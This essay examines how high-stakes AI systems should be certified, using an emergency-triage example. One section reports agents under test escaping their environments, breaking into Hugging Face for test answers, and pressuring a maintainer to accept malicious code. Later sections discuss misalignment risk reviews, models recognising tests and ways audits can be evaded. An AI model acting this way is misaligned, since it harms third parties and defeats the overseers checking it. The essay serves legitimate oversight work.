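# Who should certify high-stakes AI systems, and how certification bodies are governed

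## What certification is and who now checks AI systems

Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product, an organisation or a person meets stated requirements. The certifier is the body that examines the applicant and issues, refuses or withdraws the certificate. Boilers, aircraft, electrical goods and food-safety staff all undergo some form of certification. Germany's TÜV inspection companies date back to the explosion of a steam boiler at a brewery in 1865, which killed one person and injured several. A competent technician could have found the fault beforehand, but nobody was responsible for inspecting the boiler. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

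Governments have begun to decide who should certify AI systems, at least for high-stakes deployments, meaning those where a failure could kill people, cause very large losses or seriously harm people's rights.

An emergency department might use an AI system to rank patients by how urgently they need a doctor. Neither the patients nor the nurse who reads the ranking can inspect the system. The hospital's purchasing office can try it out, but cannot see how the developer trained it or which failures turned up during development. A certificate lets all of them rely on someone who has examined the system. Publishing everything would not replace certification. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most capable AI systems, that many of the important details are legitimately confidential and that interpreting them takes an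 expert. But the hospital must then trust the certifier instead of the developer, which is worthwhile only if the certifier deserves more trust.

### Certification and its neighbours

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" almost interchangeably when they talk about AI, which makes it hard to tell what anyone has promised. The older vocabulary of conformity assessment is clearer. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) list the steps in order: someone states requirements, someone gathers evidence, someone decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and someone attests to the result.

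An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Suppose the emergency system may place no more than one in 200 patients with a life-threatening condition below the top two ranks. Testers would run it on several thousand past cases with known outcomes and count how many such patients it ranked too low. Carnahan and Phelps insist that testing includes no attestation, so the result is evidence, and someone must still decide whether the system meets the requirement.

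An audit is an examination of records, controls and practices against stated criteria. The auditors would read the developer's complaint log, find out who approved the last software update, and ask whether nurses can override a ranking and how often they do. A system can do well in the evaluation and badly in the audit if, for example, it ranks patients accurately in March but the developer has no procedure for noticing that an update in June has made the rankings less accurate.

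The certifier compares both kinds of evidence with the requirement and decides whether to sign the certificate. It later repeats some of the checks, a process the trade calls surveillance, to find out whether the certificate still holds. Surveillance matters more for AI than for water pipes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

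A certificate also covers only what its requirements cover. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the cord but not the heating element. Similarly, if the requirement for the ranking system mentions only adults, the certificate does not show that the system works for a feverish child.

A licence, unlike a certificate, is a government's permission to sell or use something, and selling or using it without one is unlawful. A legislature can make a certificate one condition of the licence, or it can leave certificates voluntary, in which case the hospital is free to buy an uncertified system. A certifier decides whether the system meets the requirements, while the licensing authority can also consider matters outside the certifier's role, such as whether a region short of doctors has any better option.

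Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body above the certifier, that the certifier is competent and independent. The accreditor checks whether the certifier's examiners know enough emergency medicine and statistics, whether they apply the same method to every applicant, and whether anyone can pressure them. It does not re-examine the ranking system.

### The chain, and who watches each link

Put together, these roles form a chain.

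| Link | Its task in the emergency-ranking case | Who watches it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Writes the requirements for ranking systems and for the bodies that certify them | Its own members, and the governments and buyers who choose whether to use the text |
| Accreditor | Examines the certifier's competence and independence | Other accreditors, through peer assessment |
| Certifier | Examines the ranking system and issues, refuses or withdraws the certificate | The accreditor, a regulator, or both |
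| Applicant | Builds the system, supplies the evidence and keeps to the certificate's conditions | The certifier, through surveillance |

The best-known standard-setter, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes standards but does not issue certificates. It recommends that new certification bodies follow the relevant standard, but leaves them to decide whether to seek accreditation. Unless a law or a customer requires accreditation, a certifier may operate without it, and a hospital looking at one of its certificates might not notice.

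The top of the chain is weaker than newcomers tend to expect. Accreditors work to an international standard, and Carnahan and Phelps explain that they attest to their own compliance with it. Staff from similar bodies then assess one another, which adds some confidence and helps countries accept each other's results. The system therefore rests on self-attestation and the opinion of peers, even though it was set up to avoid relying on developers' claims about their own products. Self-attestation is less of a problem for accreditors because they have little riding on any one product. But the peers all have an interest in mutual acceptance, and their assessments should not be mistaken for supervision. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains that a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has managed the international recognition arrangements since 1 January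 2026, replacing two older bodies that shared the work.

Governments can approve and check certifiers themselves. For example, the American workplace-safety agency OSHA recognises and audits private laboratories that test products for use at work. EU member states designate certifiers under EU law, and certifiers can use accreditation as one way to show their competence.

### Who is doing the checking

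ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, classifies checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. The developer carries out a first-party check, a customer or someone who represents users carries out a second-party check, and a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product carries out a third-party check. ISO/IEC still count an outside consultant's work as first-party when the consultant acts on the developer's behalf and under its control.

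The developer knows the ranking system best because it has the training data, the engineers and the record of past failures, but it also has a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in self-assessment: developers cannot foresee every risk their systems create outside the company, and the people who must judge whether a release is safe are under commercial pressure. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's own declaration suitable mainly where the consequences of a failure are low, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. A recall would come too late for a patient who had already waited three hours with an undiagnosed heart attack.

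The hospital, as second party, has better incentives than the developer. It also has records of the patients it treats, which the developer may lack, and can find out that the system misjudges people who are not fluent in the local language. But it usually cannot examine the developer's internal work, and if forty hospitals buy the system, each must repeat the same checks. A third party can do the checks once for all of them and can examine confidential material that the developer would never give to forty customers.

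Regulators fit awkwardly into this scheme. ISO/IEC count those that protect consumers as second parties, while an older NIST page, *Learn the Basics*, lists government as a separate fourth party. Carnahan and Phelps simply describe federal, state and local certification programmes for things as different as meat and amusement rides. The label probably matters less than independence, which ISO/IEC define as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality, which they define separately as objectivity about the outcome. A testing firm can be independent of a developer without being impartial, if it takes no orders from the developer but its staff are hoping for next year's contract.

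### Who checks AI systems in late 2026

AI developers test their own models before release and usually publish the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies the new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that these reports can give little detail about how the company reached its results.

A small group of non-profits evaluates developers' AI models. METR, one of the most prominent, assesses what models can do and how they behave; SecureBio tests what they know about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field amounts to a few dozen organisations worldwide. These evaluators have to work fast. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio reported that it got four. According to a voluntary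 standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit the time available, so the evaluation covered less than planned.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. This is about the best evidence so far that outside testing of these models has any effect. It supports testing by capable people with good access, but it doesn't show whether a formal certificate would add any benefit.

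Commercial firms are also starting to check AI systems. In September 2026 the consultancy Accenture and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Irregular, a private laboratory, runs security tests for OpenAI. Schellman, an American assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors, which is a fair question, though Desai has a commercial interest in the answer.

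In the European Union, certificates can carry legal force. A notified body is a certifier that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law, and the EU's AI Act gives such bodies a part in checking some high-risk AI systems. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work at the German accreditation body, criticize this design in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They argue that the Act relies on procedures from older product laws, that the resulting risk classes take too little account of dangers specific to AI, and that several of the procedures may not suit AI systems. On that view, a body experienced with medical devices could still be unsuited to assess software that ranks patients.

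The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), states that safety claims for AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they picked. This is a reasonable description of most of the outside work on the leading models, but "entirely" goes too far, given the two government institutes.

### Why demand rose in 2026

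In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into other people's computers. An agent is an AI model with tools that can act over many steps on its own. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had escaped the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI brought in two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported four cases of unauthorised access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta also disclosed an incident.

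Some of the incidents happened during the checkers' own tests. Irregular had meant to isolate an OpenAI model, but a configuration error gave it live internet access and it broke into a real website, as Digital Trends reported in *Once again, OpenAI and Anthropic AI models are going rogue*. The UK institute ran 122 tests on seven models and found 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond what the test allowed. In the worst sequence, an agent invented online identities and pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Stokel-Walker explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so the agent had not broken out, and that it had no purpose-built monitoring to watch the runs live. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told him that a system asked to hack will hack,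 and that talk of rogue AI obscures the human decisions behind such incidents. Others see the same events as a sign of stubborn misbehaviour in the models. On either reading, anyone setting up a certifier needs somebody competent to check how the tests are run, including tests run by independent bodies.

Chief executives of the leading companies soon called for outside evaluators, and on 18 September more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), whose conditions include independence, relevant expertise and openness about methods. California enacted standards for independent verification organizations, the American name for private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or developers. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with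 four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes the accord as a change of position for an administration whose officials had distrusted the most likely reviewers on ideological grounds.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the requirements must exist before an audit starts, but the companies may hire auditors a month before even their own standards are in place. The accord also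 does not provide for a certificate at the end of the audit.

The agreement also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The hospital with its ranking system faces the same gap. Is an emergency physician, a statistician, a security tester, or a lay board advised by all three competent to judge the system? How can a certifier prove its competence to people who cannot assess it themselves, when the field is so small that experts have probably crossed paths with the people they examine, as the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield told NPR? What keeps a competent certifier true to its purpose once it depends on developers for access, and often for income?

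## Deciding what the certificate covers

What the certificate covers determines whether the hospital needs a physician, a statistician or a security tester to judge its ranking system. A certificate could state that the developer manages its AI work in an orderly way, that it follows its own safety rules, that those rules are good enough, or that the system works in this emergency department. A vendor could advertise any of these as "certified AI", but only the last would give a nurse much information about the ranking on the screen. Jacobs and colleagues trace a similar link in European law, where the procedure that the AI Act assigns to a type of system affects the requirements its certifiers must meet.

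### The developer's management system

A management system is the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. An organisation that wants a certificate must define which activities the system covers, write an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

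The certifier's auditors read these documents, sample the records and interview staff. At the ranking system's developer, they would ask for the impact assessment, check whether it considers patients who don't speak the local language, and find out which manager approved it. An experienced management-system auditor who has learnt how companies build AI can do this without knowing how to test a model or recognise a heart attack.

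ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for any product. A developer can pass with a mediocre ranking system if it has assessed the risks, recorded them and followed its procedures. The developer also chooses the scope, so a certificate may cover the team that writes billing software and leave out the one that builds medical systems. A buyer should read the scope statement first. The certificate is still useful because a developer with orderly procedures is more likely to notice when an update makes its rankings less accurate.

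### Compliance with the developer's own safety framework

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In a compliance audit, the auditors take the framework as given and check whether the company ran the promised tests on time, the right people approved the release, and the promised safeguards were switched on. Most of this work is investigative, but the team also needs someone who can rerun a sample of the tests, because a badly run test leaves much the same paperwork as a good one.

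A certificate of compliance with a company's own rules does not show that the rules were worth following. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the current version of Anthropic's framework "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can alter its contents at any time. The certificate should therefore name the version of the rules audited and list what has changed since the last audit.

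The certificate should also name the document it certifies compliance with. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has accused Anthropic of adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but if Calvin's description is accurate, an auditor who certified compliance with that document alone would have no binding rule on internal use to check.

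Compliance can also be in doubt when risk is low. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for models that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A compliance auditor would have had to investigate whether they had crossed it, despite the low risk.

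### The adequacy of the framework

An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the safeguards would keep the risk acceptably low if the company followed them. This requires people who know how such models fail and how safeguards break. It also requires a decision about how much risk is acceptable, which technical knowledge alone can't settle.

Experts do not have agreed methods for the gravest risks either. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught their models to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are also too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce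 new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too.

Companies have commercial reasons to resist disclosing evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the result. One of Anthropic's founders said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Readers must then trust METR's judgement, which Cotra wants to avoid.

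A certifier can probably attest today that a leading developer followed its framework. It can also give a reasoned opinion on whether the framework is adequate against loss of control, but it should label this as an opinion. Adequacy is easier to judge for medical software, because hospitals have records of which patients came to harm. Even there, a finding that the rules are adequate does not show that anyone follows them.

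### One system in one setting

The narrowest certificate covers one version of the ranking system, in one emergency department, for a stated use. The certifier tests the system on the hospital's past cases and then watches nurses work with it. For this, the certifier needs an emergency physician to say which patients were in danger, a statistician to design the test, and someone who understands how staff behave when the system's ranking differs from their own.

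The statistics alone can require a large number of patients. If the true rate of dangerously low rankings were exactly at the limit of one in every 200 patients with a life-threatening condition, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* such patients would be 0.995 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 598 patients. The testers therefore need about 600 such patients with no misses to be 95% confident that the system meets the requirement, or about 950 with one miss. If 3% of visitors have such a condition, finding 600 of them takes roughly 20,000 visits. A separate claim about children would need about 600 critically ill children, and a single hospital may not see that many in years.

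A pass is direct evidence about what the hospital cares about, but it does not carry over to a hospital with older patients or fewer nurses. It also leaves out much of the developer's business. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an audit establishes that one prominent system is well controlled while the company has a riskier one elsewhere. They also point out that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so testing the model alone is not enough. They conclude that auditors of the leading AI developers should look at the whole company. That makes sense if the concern is theft of a model or danger from one used internally. To protect patients, a certifier with a limited budget should start with the system in its setting and use the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as supporting evidence.

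### How deeply the certifier looks

A certifier who spent a year inside a company deserves much more trust than one who read a summary, even if both examined the same thing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditors can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
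| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the model's internals; unredacted safety arguments; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in whatever they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
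| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The largest practical step is probably from AAL-1 to AAL-2. AAL-1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, compare written policy with what staff describe, and check that the model they examined is the one customers actually use. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors can detect most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control verification, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

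Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading AI companies. Writing in January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. A high level indicates confidence in the auditor's finding, even if the finding is that a company's safeguards are terrible. A certificate should therefore state its assurance level alongside what it covers.

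### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best recent example of an adequacy assessment shows why both matter. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models. It asked METR to review the section on misalignment, which is when a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In that section, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

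Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion on eight claims. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. Other claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, deliberately engineered misalignment, and whether the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its case. For instance, models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

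In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after the company's comments but none of its conclusions. METR had seen more for other reviews. It interviewed staff for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with Anthropic's February 2026 report. The October review fits none of the assurance levels well, because METR read an internal safety argument, which belongs to AAL-2, but did not do the testing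 that even AAL-1 requires.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This reason is closest to Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities. METR put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless found the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

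The two findings are compatible. An inspector can agree that a nearly empty building is unlikely to have a deadly fire tonight and still report that its smoke alarms are unreliable. If METR had been issuing certificates, it could have certified Anthropic's claim that the risk was low in July but refused to certify that the company's methods can establish whether the risk is low. The refusal is more useful to a regulator, because reassurance based on a model's limited ability weakens with each stronger model.

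A record with few incidents can also depend on how hard someone has looked for them. METR agreed in its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because it had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that one of its four cases of unauthorised access, from January, involved an early version of the same model. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the case, and staff found it in August while gathering material for METR. The case doesn't refute METR's reasoning, because it happened during a test rather than in ordinary use, but a certifier that counts the absence of incidents as evidence should ask who searched for them and how.

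### When a certificate should lapse

Some assessments are tied to dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside four companies between 16 February and 16 March, so a reader in December knows that it describes an earlier generation of models. Other assessments state in advance which later models they cover. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its pilot assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. This avoids repeating the whole assessment for each small update, but it works only if someone checks that the new model falls within the scope.

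Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. A model's behaviour can change without any change to the model itself if the developer rewrites its standing instructions, loosens a filter, connects a new source of information or gives it a new tool. They call this "configuration drift".

For the ranking system, a new underlying model should suspend the certificate until the certifier has repeated the accuracy tests. A new power to act, such as ordering blood tests without a nurse's approval, should also suspend it, because the original examiners never considered what a wrong order could do. The same applies to a change of setting, even if the software stays the same, such as when the hospital opens a children's ward or cuts the number of nurses who check the rankings. The certifier can review a new colour scheme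 at the next scheduled visit, unless the colours show urgency. Routine updates fall between these cases, and the developer could release them under the existing certificate if it had agreed the tests and pass marks with the certifier beforehand.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The Act also lets certificates run for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, which seems long for software that may change every week. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, call for periodic re-auditing for that reason. Two of them work for a TÜV company, which has a commercial interest in more audits, but the technical argument still holds.

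Rules about changes do not help when nobody notices the change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the August report, highlights the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The gap was in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. A certificate that was issued during those months and relied on the filter would have been wrong from the first day. Fast-changing controls therefore need automatic checks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can run on a slower cycle, usually three years with a visit each year, because the responsibilities and routines it covers change less often than software.

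### What legal effect the certificate has

A certificate may be only advice. If the certifier wrongly passes the ranking system, it misleads the hospitals that rely on the certificate, though each can still run its own trial. If it wrongly refuses, the developer loses some sales but can still try to persuade buyers in other ways.

Certification mistakes can do more harm once a certificate counts as evidence in court. Suppose a patient sues after the system ranked a heart attack too low, and the developer produces its certificate to show that it took reasonable care. A judge might weigh the certificate with the other evidence. A statute could go further and presume that the developer took care unless the patient proves otherwise, or even bar the claim. A certificate granted in error then harms a patient who never saw it, because the patient must hire experts to overturn a technical finding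 that may rest on confidential material. Wrongly refusing a certificate can also hurt the developer, since later claimants will cite the refusal.

What was certified matters most here. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not evidence that the ranking was accurate. A legislature that attaches a legal presumption to "certification" without saying what the certifier must examine may protect a developer whose product nobody tested. California, Illinois and Connecticut have each had to decide what legal effect to give outside verification.

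Under EU law, by contrast, a developer that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, as Berendt and colleagues explain. They object that this lets private standards bodies, dominated by large companies, settle questions about fundamental rights. For most high-risk systems, the developer then checks its own compliance before sale. An outside certifier is usually needed when the AI is part of a product that older safety laws already cover, so the ranking system would probably need one if it counts as a medical device.

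For such products the certificate is a condition of sale, so an error affects the whole market. If the certifier wrongly passes a system, every hospital can buy it, and many will skip their own trials because they assume someone has already tested it. A wrong refusal keeps a useful system from patients, who will never know it could have helped them. Expiry is also harder to manage. If a certificate lapses on a Friday evening, the emergency department needs either a short grace period or nurses who have practised ranking patients by hand.

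Brundage and colleagues suggest choosing the level of assurance by weighing the cost of the audit against the harm a mistake would cause. On that reasoning, a few weeks of testing may be enough for an advisory certificate, while a certificate required for sale justifies months of work with access to the developer's records. The certifier should also give written reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal, which may well be heard by a judge with no experience of testing medical systems.

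## Choosing between specialists and generalists

Generalist decision-makers, such as officials, legislators, lay boards and the judges who hear appeals, decide on many subjects without expert training in this one. Specialist panels are chosen for their expert knowledge of the system or its risks. Most certification schemes use both, so the choice is mainly about whose view prevails when they disagree.

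### The case for specialists

The argument for specialists has three premises: the evidence about a high-stakes AI system is technical, the applicant knows far more about it than the people judging the application, and the worst problem with an application is often a missing test, which only someone who knows the field will notice. If so, generalists will tend to approve whatever the applicant presents well.

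Suppose the developer of the ranking system reports no misses among 600 patients with life-threatening conditions. A lay board would probably be satisfied, but an emergency physician would ask how the developer knew which patients had such conditions. If the developer used the diagnosis recorded when each patient left the department, the test would count a patient sent home with an undetected heart attack as never having been in danger. The system may have made the same mistake as the doctors and ranked that patient too low, but the test would not record a miss. Testers would have to follow patients for some weeks after the visit to find such cases, and the board could not tell from the developer's figures whether they had.

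Tests of general-purpose AI can have similar gaps. Evaluators typically try a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge over conversations hundreds of turns long, according to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organizations, concludes that governments lack the speed and expertise to regulate AI alone and should license expert-led bodies to check AI systems.

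The premises show only that specialists must examine the application. A generalist could still make the decision, since a judge with no medical training can refuse the certificate after hearing a physician explain the missing follow-up. The argument also assumes a mature field. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation and that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are. Without settled methods, specialists too can overlook the missing test.

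### The case for generalists

The limit of one dangerously low ranking in every 200 critically ill patients is a choice rather than a scientific finding. A limit of one in 400 would protect more of those patients, but the developer might have to meet it by ranking more people as urgent, which would make a child with a broken arm wait longer. A cardiologist knows what delayed treatment does to a heart attack patient, but has no special authority to decide how many hours of other people's pain are justified to prevent one such delay.

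Specialists also share assumptions and careers with the people they examine. In a field of a few dozen organisations, an examiner may have trained with the applicant's engineers or may hope to work for the applicant. These ties increase the risk of capture, in which a certifier's decisions come to favour the interests of those it certifies. Shared assumptions can mislead a panel even when its members have no such ties. If emergency physicians routinely treat the recorded diagnosis as the truth, a panel made up only of emergency physicians could overlook the patients who went home. An outsider who asks what happened to all the patients afterwards could catch the mistake.

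Finally, voters can replace a government whose officials let dangerous systems into hospitals, but they can't vote out a statistician. This check works only if the public finds out what the officials decided and why. Elections also depend on many other issues, so the threat of removal is probably weak for any single certificate.

### When expert judgement is reliable

How well experts perform seems to depend more on the task than on the person. In *Competence in Experts*, Shanteau (1992) compared earlier findings on many professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters performed well. Parole officers, stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges performed poorly, while nurses, physicians and auditors had a mixed record. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than human behaviour, saw similar cases repeatedly and soon learnt whether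 they had been right. The earlier studies used different tasks, so these lists are only a rough guide. Still, the poor record of court judges suggests that generalists can also perform poorly.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although they came from opposing schools of research. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied the skill of fire commanders. They agreed that an expert's intuition is trustworthy only if the environment has stable regularities and the expert has learned them through long practice with feedback. An expert's confidence does not prove that either condition is met.

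A statistician who reads the results of the ranking trial easily meets both conditions. A security tester partly meets them, because an attack on a safeguard either works or fails, but attackers keep changing their methods. Someone who estimates whether next year's AI model could escape human control meets neither. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, which a panel doesn't need to rely on when it can run a test. But a certifier should know which of its conclusions rest on tests and which rest on the panel's intuition.

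Specialists have done worst at forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying it in the 1980s after noticing that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts and compared them with what happened. The experts did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. They were also about as accurate outside their specialty as within it, so deep knowledge of a country helped them little in predicting its future.

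Later research found "superforecasters", who do much better and predict events across many subjects. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead. This seems to favor generalists, but superforecasters get constant practice and a score for every answer, which a minister or a lay board does not.

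### How well AI experts forecast AI

AI experts have forecast their own subject better than Tetlock's analysts forecast theirs. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Expert knowledge helped, and company leaders, who have the largest financial interest in AI, came closest, which counts against excluding insiders from a panel altogether.

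Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in maths. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd, who had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, writes that AI seems to have produced one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had also forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

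Todd's own forecasts are among those scored, and most of the questions concern benchmarks and revenue rather than safety. Forecasters did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compared survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points, and that miss may matter more to a certifier.

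A certifier should give more weight to AI experts' judgments of what a model can do today than to their predictions about its successor. If a panel had issued a three-year certificate in 2024 because its members thought some dangerous ability was decades away, the certificate could now be worthless. It is safer to test for the ability periodically and let the certificate lapse when a model shows it.

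A panel could also ask an AI for forecasts. The same Hindustan Times article cites a July analysis suggesting that AI systems now match the superforecasters. However, these systems run on models made by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a panel reviewing an application from one of these companies could end up using that company's own model to help assess it.

### What happens when officials overrule experts

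The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used advisory committees, made up mostly of physicians and scientists, for decades. The committees vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits exceed its risks, but agency officials make the decision and can ignore the vote.

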